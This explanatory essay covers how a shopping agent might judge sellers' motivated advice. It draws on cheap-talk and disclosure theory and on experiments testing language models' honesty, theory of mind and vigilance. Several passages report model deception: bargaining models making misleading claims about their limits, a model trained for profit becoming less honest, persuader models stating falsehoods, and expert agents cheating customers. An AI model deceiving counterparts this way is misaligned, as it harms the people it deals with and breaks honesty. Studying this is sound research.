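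Opposed payoffs also change what advisers do. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions online, one after the other. Competition between the players favoured dishonest advice and made people less willing to be influenced.

An agent may need several values of ρ for the same email. The dealer and the user both want the right delivery address on the parcel. They probably both want a laptop she won't send back, although the dealer cares less about this if he doesn't accept returns. Their interests are opposed on price.

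### When the commission is unknown

The participants in these experiments knew how large the bonus was, but a shopping agent usually won't. Suppose the agent thinks the selfish dealer is equally likely to earn a commission of 1 on the 14-inch or no commission. It might seem natural to average 0.51 and 0.60, which gives about 0.55.

The correct answer is 0.54, because the recommendation is evidence that the dealer earns a commission. A dealer with a commission recommends the 14-inch laptop about 96% of the time, and a dealer without one recommends it half the time. So after the recommendation, the agent should put the probability of a commission at 66% and give more weight to the lower figure. The correction is small, but it would grow if the agent kept seeing the dealer recommend the same laptop to very different customers.

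The agent can learn about benevolence in a similar way. Suppose it knows about the commission but can't tell whether the dealer's λ is 0.2 or 0.8, and considers them equally likely. If he recommends the 15-inch, on which he earns nothing, the probability that he is the benevolent type rises from 50% to 90%. If he recommends the 14-inch, it falls to 39%. The agent therefore learns more from a recommendation against his interest than from one in line with it, unless he recommended against his interest to win trust for a larger sale later.

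*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models this kind of learning in more detail, with an observer who updates beliefs about another person's social preferences after each of that person's choices. The best-fitting version of the model needed seven parameters, including separate ones for altruism, envy and guilt. The paper also found that antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates suggested. A single λ between 0 and 1 can't represent an author who wants the reader to lose out. This hardly matters for most sellers, who want money and don't wish to hurt anyone, but it could matter for a reviewer with a grudge.

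The evidence is mixed on whether it helps people to ask about an unknown commission or to require sellers to reveal it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it clear the adviser is lying, whereas real bias is usually less obvious. An agent could do better than people if it reliably discounted a recommendation once it knew about the commission, but it would still have to decide by how much.

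### When the dealer expects suspicion

In the formal model, the speaker assumes that the listener believes whatever he tells her. Real sellers know that buyers are suspicious and may inflate their claims to compensate, so an agent can't safely apply a fixed discount if the author knows what it is. Suppose the workshop measures the batteries at 80% of their original capacity. If the dealer expects the agent to subtract five points from whatever he claims, he can write 85%. If the agent anticipates this and subtracts ten, the dealer can write 90%.

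Cain and colleagues found in 2005 that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest could give more biased advice than they would have otherwise, partly because they had a strategic reason to exaggerate and partly because they felt that the disclosure gave them moral permission. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). If disclosure makes advisers exaggerate, and listeners don't discount the advice enough, the listeners can end up worse off than if they hadn't been told about the conflict.

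Some advisers are less calculating than this. Ballyk (2024), in *Paternalistic Persuasion*, studied advisers trying to help people who were wary of the advisers' incentives. Nearly 80% of the advisers sent recommendations that were not the best for the situation. People who want to persuade a suspicious listener often fail to do it well, so the naive-listener assumption may be roughly right for an ordinary seller writing an email. It is a worse assumption for a company that can test thousands of messages on the same shopping agent.

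Suspicion can also make honest advice less useful. Suppose the dealer expects the user to follow his recommendation only three times in four, and otherwise to buy the other laptop. His recommendation then has half as much effect on what she buys, so he has less reason to choose it carefully. In the formal model, a recommendation from the benevolent dealer without a commission now raises the probability to 0.69 instead of 0.83. After a recommendation from the selfish dealer with a commission, the probability stays at about 0.51 or 0.52. Under these assumptions, an agent known to be sceptical gets less useful advice from the benevolent dealer and gains very little in return.

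### Experts with something to sell

Oktar and colleagues leave out competence. Their speaker always knows what each option is worth to the listener, whereas a real dealer may misjudge what the user's office needs. Suppose an adviser forms a firm opinion about whether the 14-inch suits the user, and is right 70% of the time. If the adviser is benevolent and earns no commission, a recommendation raises the probability that it suits the user to 0.63, compared with 0.83 if the adviser were always right. A benevolent expert who earns a commission raises it to 0.75, so a well-meaning amateur can be a poorer guide than an expert with a conflict of interest, provided the expert has some goodwill. If the expert has little goodwill (λ = 0.2), the probability is back at 0.51 and the amateur is the better source.

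In this version, a commission also weakens an expert's advice more than an amateur's, because the amateur's advice had less information to lose. The benevolent expert's figure drops about eight points, from 0.83 to 0.75, while the 70% adviser's drops only three, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, found that people treat experts in a similar way. They asked 121 students to value hypothetical used cars, based on the "blue book" price (a standard guide price) and estimates from people who had inspected the car. These people ranged from ordinary drivers to expert mechanics, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent. The source's relationship to the buyer or seller affected the students' valuations more when the source was more expert.

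Their explanation is that people first correct an estimate for bias and then decide how much weight to give it. When the students were judging a fair price, they treated a $500 estimate as about $502 if it came from an independent source, $459 from a friend of the seller and $538 from a friend of the buyer. Expertise mostly determined the weight, but friendship with the seller reduced it. Relative to a weight of 1 for the blue book price, an independent expert's estimate had a weight of 4.33, compared with 2.77 for an expert who was the seller's friend.

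Suppose a car has a blue book price of $450 and an expert mechanic values it at $500. The weights that Birnbaum and Stegner fitted imply that the students would value it at about $490 if the mechanic is independent and about $454 if he is the seller's friend. They would still use the friend's estimate, but they would correct it so much that it hardly moved them from the blue book price.

These figures describe what students did with imaginary cars, so an agent shouldn't adopt them as they are. But keeping the two adjustments separate seems right, because they call for different evidence. If the dealer's battery figures are always five points too high, the agent can subtract five and still learn a lot from them. If they are too high for one laptop and too low for the next, with no pattern, no correction will help, and the agent should give them less weight.

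The agent can also reduce the effect of an expert's bias by changing the question it asks. In the laptop example, the commission distorts the dealer's advice because he earns it on only one of the two laptops. If he earned the same commission on both, it would give him no reason to favor either, and the selfish dealer's recommendation would again be worth 0.60, as it would be with no commission. So an agent that doubts the dealer's advice on what to buy might first narrow the choice to laptops on which he earns about the same, then ask which of them comes back for repair least often.

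## Lies, selective truths and silence: what a statement reveals about its author

Besides giving recommendations such as "I'd take the 14-inch", a seller makes factual claims, praises the product and leaves some facts out. To learn anything from these, the agent has to consider what else the seller could have written and what the seller would have lost by making a false statement.

### Five ways a listing can mislead

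Suppose the dealer's workshop measured one laptop's battery at 70% of its original capacity, when most buyers would expect about 80%. The listing could leave a buyer with too high an estimate in any of five ways:

| Kind | What the listing contains | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The battery holds 90% of its original capacity." | The dealer has seen the 70% result and wants buyers to believe something better. |
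| Misleading truth | "We have measured batteries as high as 95% in this model." | This was true of one laptop he sold in spring. He expects buyers to assume that this one is similar. |
| Sales puffery | "Unbeatable battery life!" | The phrase is too vague for anyone to check, and he doesn't expect buyers to take it literally. |
| Omission | The processor, memory and screen size, but nothing about the battery | He left the result out because it would lower the price. |
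| Honest error | "The battery holds 90% of its original capacity." | A technician copied the figure from the next laptop on the bench, and the dealer believes it. |

The lie and the honest error would be worded identically, so the agent can't tell them apart by reading more closely. The difference hardly matters for the battery, because a test would expose either one, but it matters more for the rest of the listing. A dealer who lied about the battery may also have lied about the screen, while a copying mistake is mainly a reason to doubt the workshop's records.

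Some authors neither know nor care whether a statement is true. *AVCORP* (2026), a framework for identifying deception, puts them in a separate class, which includes people who use jargon to seem credible. A dealer who lists every battery at "90%" because buyers like the number would belong there, and his figure is no evidence about any particular battery, even when it happens to be right.

Psychologists call the use of misleading truths paltering. Authors can also mislead with true statements unintentionally. *Misleading Health Consumers Through Violations of Communicative Norms* argues that the American Diabetes Association did this on its "Diabetes Myths" website. Calling a statement a myth implies that it is clearly false, but the association's "myths" aren't clearly false. An agent that notices a misleading truth should therefore correct for it without assuming that the author meant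 to deceive.

In the laboratory, few persuaders rely on misleading truths alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people and language models tried to talk others into an answer that was sometimes wrong. The language models told outright falsehoods in 51% of their conversations, and the humans did in 49%. The models made misleading statements in 37% and the humans in 25%, but only 1.4% of all conversations contained a misleading statement and no false one. A real dealer who lies risks refunds and bad reviews, so listings may contain a higher share of careful half-truths. The experiments' judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, which suggests that a filter for such statements would make many mistakes.

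In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a larger difference. When researchers restricted a model to true statements, its arguments for conspiracy theories lost about two-thirds of their effect, though they still increased belief. The results are probably compatible, because few facts support a conspiracy theory, while a seller can find something good to say about almost any laptop. An agent that checks a listing one sentence at a time could therefore find every sentence true and still reach a false conclusion.

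### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the author loses nothing by making it and the reader can't check it. Crawford and Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such statements can convey when author and reader want different things. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model, which also fits a laptop sale.

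The laptop's condition is a score from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The dealer knows the score, and the agent has to guess it from what he writes. The agent wants an accurate guess. The dealer wants the guess to be 12 points too high, but no higher, because a badly disappointed buyer will return the laptop.

Exact numbers can't stay credible here, because the dealer would inflate them to make up for any discount he expected.

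Vaguer descriptions can be credible. Suppose dealers write "poor" for any laptop below 26 and "good" for any above it. The agent then guesses the middle of each range, 13 for "poor" and 63 for "good". Each dealer wants a guess 12 points above his laptop's true quality. A dealer whose laptop is at 20 wants a guess of 32, which is closer to 13 than to 63, so he truthfully writes "poor". A dealer at 30 wants 42, which is closer to 63, so he truthfully writes "good". The line falls at 26 because a dealer there wants 38, which is halfway between 13 and 63.

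The dealer is honest in this case because the only exaggeration available is too big for him. A third description would give him a smaller one, and he would use it. In general, if the dealer wants the guess to be *g* points too high and there are *N* descriptions, the lowest range has this width:

(100 − 2gN(N − 1)) / N

Each range is 4g points wider than the one below it, where g is how many points too high the dealer wants the guess to be. The lowest range must have a positive width, which limits the number of descriptions. There can be at most seven when g is 1, four when g is 4, three when g is 8, and two when g is 12. When g is 25 or more, only one description is left, so every dealer writes the same thing and the agent learns nothing.

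These numbers are upper limits. If the agent ignored everything the dealer wrote, the dealer would have no reason to write anything meaningful, and the agent would be right to ignore him. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is possible however close the two sides' interests are.

If only price matters, the dealer always gains when the agent thinks the laptop is better. If the words "excellent condition" raised the price, every dealer would use them, so the agent couldn't use them to tell one laptop from another. The same dealer can still tell the agent something about whether a laptop suits video editing, because he doesn't want the buyer to return it.

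In most cheap-talk experiments, senders reveal more than theory predicts for people who care only about their own payoff, and receivers trust them too much. *Why Don't People Lie More* traces some of this honesty to senders overestimating how convincing true messages are. When lying would have earned them more, most senders whose task was to persuade still told the truth, while most senders without that task lied. A person selling one old laptop may therefore be more candid than the theory suggests, but a firm that measures which of its listings sell best would probably discover this mistake.

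### What silence means

In disclosure, unlike in cheap talk, the reader can verify what the seller reveals, so the seller can withhold a fact but can't make one up.

Suppose batteries come in five levels, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and all are equally common. Every seller has a genuine certificate of his battery's level and can show it for free. Buyers pay more for a better battery, and if they see no certificate, they pay for the average battery among the sellers who show none. Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 what follows:

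| Round | Sellers who are still silent | Average among them | Who gains by showing a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80 | 90 and 100 |
| 2 | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 60, 70 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | Nobody |

The rounds are steps in the buyers' and sellers' reasoning and need not happen one after another. At the end, the buyer knows every battery's level, even if its seller showed nothing. Economists call this unravelling. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) states that "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

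The result depends on the buyer knowing that every seller has a certificate. Suppose instead that only half do, regardless of battery level. Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 have nothing to show, and their batteries average 80. Among the other 500, the sellers with 80, 90 or 100 show their certificates, and the 200 with 60 or 70 keep quiet. The batteries of the 700 silent sellers then average (500 × 80 + 200 × 65)/700, or about 75.7.

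The rounds stop there because a seller with 70 does better by staying silent and being mistaken for a 75.7, while a seller with 80 does better by showing his certificate. Only 200 of the 700 silent sellers, or 29%, are hiding anything. An agent should therefore lower its estimate of a silent seller's battery without treating him as dishonest.

How far the agent should lower its estimate of the battery depends on how common certificates are. If nine sellers in ten had one, even those with a result of 70 would show it, and batteries with no figure listed would average about 67. About 64% of the sellers who gave no figure would then be hiding a bad result. A missing figure should therefore lower the estimate more on a marketplace where nearly every listing includes one than on a site where few do.

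Unravelling can also fail because disclosure is expensive, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this happens only if the cost outweighs the benefit of disclosing. Suppose every seller can get a certificate for a fee equal to what buyers would pay for 4 extra points of battery. The rounds still end with only the 60s silent. If the fee is worth 12 points, the rounds end with the 60s, 70s and 80s silent, because their average is 70 and a seller with an 80 would be left with 68 after paying the fee.

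An agent has an advantage over someone skimming a page because it can easily ask each seller for the battery figure. A seller who never mentioned the battery may not have thought of it, but one who answers every question in an email except the one about the battery has probably noticed that question. He could also reply that he never tested the battery, which would be easy to say even if it were false, but it might be true.

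Human readers infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin studied disclosure in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports that receivers in that experiment were not sceptical enough when a sender revealed nothing. Senders therefore had good reason to hide bad results, and did. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades have also found more concealment than disclosure theory predicts.

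### Choosing which truths to tell

A seller with a lot of evidence rarely needs to be silent, because some of it is usually favorable. Suppose the workshop has certified the batteries of all 20 laptops the user wants, and the dealer attaches three certificates to his email, all showing 100. The dealer chose which three to send, and an ordinary batch of 20, with the five levels equally likely, contains at least three batteries at 100 about 79% of the time. The agent therefore learns very little about the other 17 from the certificates. If the agent had picked the three laptops at random, they would be much stronger evidence, because three random picks from an ordinary batch would all be at 100 less than 1% of the time.

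If the three certificates show 80 instead, the agent should lower its estimate of the batch, even though it would have expected an average of 80 before reading the email. A dealer who could choose any three would have sent better ones if he had them, so the other 17 batteries are presumably at 80 or below, with an average of about 68. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains it as the reasoning of a listener who considers what a speaker with an agenda would have said if the facts had been better.

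Farina and colleagues tested how people handle selected evidence. A sender saw evidence about a hidden value and could show a limited number of pieces to a receiver. The receiver tried to guess the value, while the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Depending on the treatment, the sender could show one piece or three, and had exactly that many, 10 or 50 to choose from.

Senders often hid bad evidence when they had no choice of what evidence to show, but with plenty to choose from, they stopped hiding and showed their best. A minority, whom the researchers call "deception averse", refused to show high evidence that would have misled the receiver when the hidden value was low.

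Receivers became more sceptical as the sender's choice widened, but their guesses were too high in all six treatments. They did fairly well with unselected evidence and made larger mistakes, of about equal size, with concealed evidence and selected evidence. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. Forcing senders to use all their slots would hardly help, since a sender with 50 pieces of evidence fills the slots anyway.

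The participants also knew how much evidence the sender had, which a shopping agent usually won't know. The agent can ask how many batteries the workshop tested. Better still, it can pick three serial numbers itself and ask for those certificates, so that the dealer no longer chooses which ones it sees.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) modelled a credulous and a vigilant listener in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The credulous listener assumes that speakers want to inform, so it learns quickly from honest speakers, but biased ones can easily persuade it. The vigilant listener considers what else the speaker could have said. It needs more statements, but it gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade. Fang and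 others returned to the subject in a 2026 paper, *Selective truths: How speakers mislead and listeners miss it?*, whose title fits the overoptimism that Farina and colleagues measured.

### Signals that cost something

A seller who can't prove a fact can sometimes do something that would be too expensive if the fact were false. Economists call this a costly signal. Grossman's 1981 paper covered the standard example, a warranty, alongside disclosure.

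Suppose a repair costs the dealer $120. If his laptops are good, 5% fail within a year, and a one-year warranty costs him an average of $6 per laptop. If they are bad, 30% fail and the warranty costs him $36. Buyers will pay $20 more for a laptop with a warranty, so offering one earns a dealer with good laptops $14 per laptop and loses a dealer with bad laptops $16. Only the dealer with good laptops will offer a warranty, so an agent that sees one can infer that the laptops are good.

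The inference holds only while the extra price is between $6 and $36. If buyers paid $40 more, both dealers would offer the warranty, so the warranty would no longer distinguish them. The user may still want it because it would cover repairs.

A warranty is also a weaker signal if the dealer can avoid paying. Suppose exclusions and postage costs discourage so many customers that only one in four with a faulty laptop gets a repair. The dealer with bad laptops then expects to pay $9 instead of $36, so he can profitably offer the warranty too. If nobody could enforce the warranty, it would be cheap talk. The agent should read the terms and find out who pays the claims before treating a warranty as evidence of quality.

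Some older signals have probably become weaker. A long, careful email about what the user's office needs used to show that the dealer had spent time on the user's order. It is now much weaker evidence of that, because a language model can write one in seconds.

### How language models behave in these games

Researchers have mostly tested language models as senders of messages, so there is little evidence about how they read them, which is what a shopping agent does most. There appears to be no published test of whether a model infers that a battery is bad when the seller provides no certificate for it. Existing studies also disagree about how honest models are.

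Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the sender's role in the cheap-talk game described above. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias and hardly tried to be vague. A model that knew the value was 50 and wanted a guess of 62 would write 62. With a 12-point bias, their messages carried about 82% of the possible information, compared with 18% under the two-description scheme. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

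Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers told the models how many descriptions the theory allows, the strongest model stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages. But using the ranges usually left the models worse off, because the receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned to undo their exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the results don't show what models would do where vagueness benefits them.

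Bargaining gives a model more to gain from misleading the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model haggle over groceries. In some conditions, one side knew both parties' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model rated the informed side's honesty about its limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness). All five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for statements that are "misleading but technically true".

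The uninformed side was mildly credulous, averaging between 2.2 and 2.7 on another scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means evaluating the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them without pushing back. The averages were mostly below 2 when neither side knew the other's limit. So the models were more trusting when the other side knew more than they did, which is also when a false claim could do the most harm.

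Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible from these deals. It bargained better but became less honest. A dealer who trains a sales agent to maximize profit might also make it less honest, without ever asking it to lie. So a user's agent shouldn't assume that another AI agent is candid just because models were candid in the cheap-talk game.

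All these honesty scores depend on how a judge reads the messages. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) used a language model to label buyers' messages as truthful, deceptive or withholding, and it treats those labels as exploratory, not as measured rates of intentional deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues checked their scores with judges from other companies, which ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but gave different absolute scores. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

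An agent may also reveal too much in its own messages. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* with a party game called The Chameleon. Every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player says a single related word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If caught, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word.

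With four players and 16 possible words, GPT-5 players caught a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because their clues gave away the secret word. They could have won 23% of games by giving clues unrelated to the word and always voting for the first player. The researchers also told some models to conceal more, but this made little difference. A shopping agent could make the same mistake with a dealer. Even if it never states the user's budget, its questions about particular laptops may let the dealer work it out.

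The few studies of models as readers have found that they sometimes trust too much and sometimes too little. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used only true fragments to lead models from 14 families to false beliefs, with success rates above 70%. Models built for reasoning were more susceptible. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that small models changed their moves much less often from round to round when they could exchange messages first. This shows that such messages affect what models do, but neither side in the games had private information to hide.

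*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found the opposite problem, too little trust, in a simulated market for expert services where customers can't tell whether they need the cheap treatment or the expensive one. When customers could verify which treatment they had received, no language-model customer went to a language-model expert. They stayed away even when an expert's prices gave it the same profit on both treatments, and so no reason to recommend the wrong one. Their distrust was mostly justified, because most experts cheated when they could. But they also avoided the one kind of expert that was honest, even though its prices were evidence that they could trust it.

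## Can language models recognise motives? The theory-of-mind evidence

A model that trusts a dealer too readily may have missed his motive, or may have recognised it and then not used it. A developer would have to fix these two problems differently. To find out whether models can work out what people think and want, researchers first used tests that psychologists had designed for children.

### False-belief stories

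In the best-known theory-of-mind test, a child follows a story in which a girl called Sally puts her marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box when she isn't looking. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the basket" has kept Sally's belief separate from the facts.

*ToMBench* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so well on such stories in 2023 that some researchers thought theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously. Others soon found that models gave inconsistent answers after small changes to the stories. If the basket and the box were glass, for example, Sally could see where the marble was, but a model that had only learned the usual story would still answer that she would look in the basket. Critics compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

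*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a harder test called ExploreToM, which automatically searches for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on it. Extra training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so models can learn to solve them, but this is little evidence of how they would do in other situations.

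Newer models do much better on written tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds. Llama 2 models from 2023 got about half right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80%. The kinds of question used in earlier tests are now too easy to tell the best models apart, with average scores clustered between 90% and 100%.

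The models did worst on questions about what another person can see or hear. Their median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Tong and colleagues also found that models did markedly worse on a new task about harmful intentions than on other questions about intention. This second weakness probably matters more for an agent reading email, which seldom has to work out what someone can see. However, the models had to answer immediately with a single letter, and might do better with time to reason.

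### Knowing what a partner knows, and using it

*Position* (2024) argues that most theory-of-mind tests are wrong to measure "literal" theory of mind, the ability to report what someone else believes when asked. People usually care more about "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act on that knowledge. In simple games, models sometimes showed either ability without the other.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Several copies of a model controlled characters in a simulated house, where each character knew different things and could send only a few messages. For example, one character might put a bowl on a table in a room that another can't enter. If the second character has to confirm that the bowl is there, the first must realise that the second needs that information and send a message.

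On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. The software that wrote the hard tasks started mostly from tasks that models had already failed, which makes this result less surprising. On the standard tasks, a Gemini Flash model succeeded in 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. So a model's answers about other parties are a poor guide to how well it will deal with them, and can overstate or understate its ability.

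*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one plays a chef and the other a pilot, and the words are "oven", "cockpit", "tray" and "tree". If each knows the other's job, both should choose "tray", which has some connection with both jobs. If only the chef knows the other's job, both should choose "cockpit", because the pilot has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, both should choose "tree", because it doesn't depend on either job.

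Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew more, often because they confused their own knowledge with their partner's. A shopping agent with this weakness might read a reviewer's report of swollen batteries, assume the dealer knew about them too, and mistake his ignorance for a lie.

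A shopping agent also has to find out what the other side knows and wants, which none of these tests requires. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025 that works through a problem at length before it answers. o3 had to persuade a simple program to choose one of three policy proposals. It would lose if it revealed every fact, so it had to pick the facts that mattered to that program.

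When o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for human players. When it had to find out by asking, it succeeded 6% of the time, which was no better than chance, while humans succeeded 29% of the time. In that second condition, o3 asked fewer questions than the humans did and revealed about twice as many facts.

Dealers rarely tell an agent what they know and want, so the 6% is the more relevant figure for shopping. It probably understates what a current agent could do with a real dealer, because o3 is an old model and the program never volunteered anything. When Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people who played the same role, o3 persuaded 51% of them without seeing their knowledge or values, compared with 34% for human persuaders. A dealer's AI agent could therefore be very persuasive without understanding the buyer.

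### What a story leaves out

A model that fails the Sally story would have trouble with many ordinary emails, such as one from a dealer who gives a battery figure without knowing that his technician copied it wrongly. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, as Moore and colleagues point out, a simple rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to get the answer right.

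Reading a dealer's email also differs from reading a story about Sally. The story's narrator is reliable and provides every fact that matters, whereas the dealer chooses what to include. Unlike Sally, the dealer wants something from the reader. The test also includes a direct question about Sally's beliefs, but a user who asks for 20 laptops doesn't ask what the dealer hopes to achieve, so the agent has to consider that without being prompted.

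A better test would give the model advice from someone with something to gain and measure how far the model believed the advice. Wu and colleagues ran three such experiments, each more realistic than the last.

### Advice and spied answers

The simplest experiment tested whether models distinguish deliberate advice from information that nobody meant to share. Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue. Player 1 saw an easy version of each picture, and Player 2 saw a harder version with the same answer. Player 2 made a guess, saw a number from Player 1 and could then revise the guess. The number was either Player 1's advice or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 had "spied".

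GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their answers less toward another player's advice than toward an answer they had spied, as people had in an earlier version of the game. They also shifted less when the players were competing, and competition affected them more than it affected people. This is a basic form of vigilance, but the instructions made it easy. Unlike a dealer's email, they warned the models that advice didn't have to be honest, and they explained that spying always revealed the other player's real answer.

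Asking the models to reason first made them more trusting. In three of four cases, they moved their guesses more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved theirs 34% of the way when given advice and 37% when they had spied on the answer. The models' greater trust may have been sensible, since GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than a fifth of the time and Player 1 had the easier picture. But more reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more sceptical.

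### Strangers, friends and referral bonuses

Wu and colleagues then gave ten models the decisions about credit cards, houses and prescriptions that Oktar and colleagues had given to people, again with 16 combinations of speaker and incentive.

Like the human participants, each model rated the option, the speakers' goodwill and the value of the incentives, here from 0 to 100 and in separate conversations. Wu and colleagues put the speaker and incentive ratings into Oktar and colleagues' formal model of motivated advice, and checked how closely its predictions matched the model's ratings of the option. They also compared those ratings with people's:

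| Language model | Type | Correlation with the formal model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Large | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.326 | 0.643 |
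| Llama 3.1-8B | Small | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Small | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Small | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The large non-reasoning models adjusted their trust roughly in line with the formal model's recommendations, and they matched people's ratings even more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that these models may share human habits of judgement that the formal model leaves out. Sharing those habits is partly a drawback, because people tend to discount biased advice too little.

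The reasoning models' worse performance is more surprising. DeepSeek-R1's low average comes entirely from one of the two roles it played. When the prompt addressed it as the person receiving the recommendation, its correlation with the formal model was 0.793. When a user described the recommendation and asked for its opinion, the correlation was −0.141, so its ratings no longer followed who was speaking or what they stood to gain. A shopping agent is partly in both roles, since it reads the dealer's email itself but buys for someone else.

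Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Wu and colleagues limited reasoning models to 750 tokens of output (roughly 500 to 600 words), which such a model can use up before it finishes reasoning. They also ran these models only ten times per setting, compared with at least 40 times for most others. The result is a reason to test reasoning models separately, but it doesn't establish that reasoning makes a model less vigilant.

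The task was also easier than it looks. Each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, which made it clear that only the speaker and the incentive changed. The conversation also included the exact size of every incentive, which a dealer seldom reveals.

### Three hundred YouTube sponsorships

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues used the sponsored segments of 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read the transcript, the video's title and the channel's description. They rated the advertised product's quality, how good the deal was for the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. The researchers again tested whether the quality ratings followed from the other two ratings.

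Correlations with the formal model were weak, ranging from −0.011 to 0.190 across 12 combinations of model, role and prompting method. GPT-4o had scored about 0.9 with credit cards, houses and prescriptions, but its highest score here was 0.121.

All 12 correlations rose when the prompt included an extra sentence instructing the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, specifically the channel's intentions and incentives. Eight of the increases were statistically significant. The highest correlation was 0.312, up from −0.006, for GPT-4o answering directly as the user's assistant. Even that accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the quality ratings.

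The prompt's wording made a difference. In the same setting, asking what the speaker was trying to achieve left GPT-4o's correlation at −0.010, while asking whether the recommendation might be biased raised it to 0.232. A developer who wants an agent to consider motives should probably mention incentives explicitly, and should test the wording.

With the extra sentence in place, Wu and colleagues also compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest. When GPT-4o answered directly in the viewer's role, its correlation was 0.386 for short transcripts and −0.001 for long ones. The correlation was higher for short transcripts in 10 of 12 such comparisons, and in the other two both correlations were effectively zero. They attribute this to long pitches containing more material that distracts the model from the speaker's motives. If they are right, a dealer could make an agent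 less vigilant just by writing more.

The evidence for the length effect is weaker than it looks. Six of the 24 correlations are zero to at least 14 decimal places, which would almost never happen by chance with real ratings. One of the two sets of numbers probably didn't vary at all in those cases. If so, those six correlations aren't evidence about vigilance.

### Were the models really less vigilant?

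The low YouTube scores may have other causes. A longer pitch usually includes more facts about the product, such as what it does and what it costs. A sensible reader would base more of a quality rating on those facts and less on the speaker's motives, but the formal model includes only motives, so this would count as a failure. Wu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the language models were responding to signs of competence, which the formal model leaves out too.

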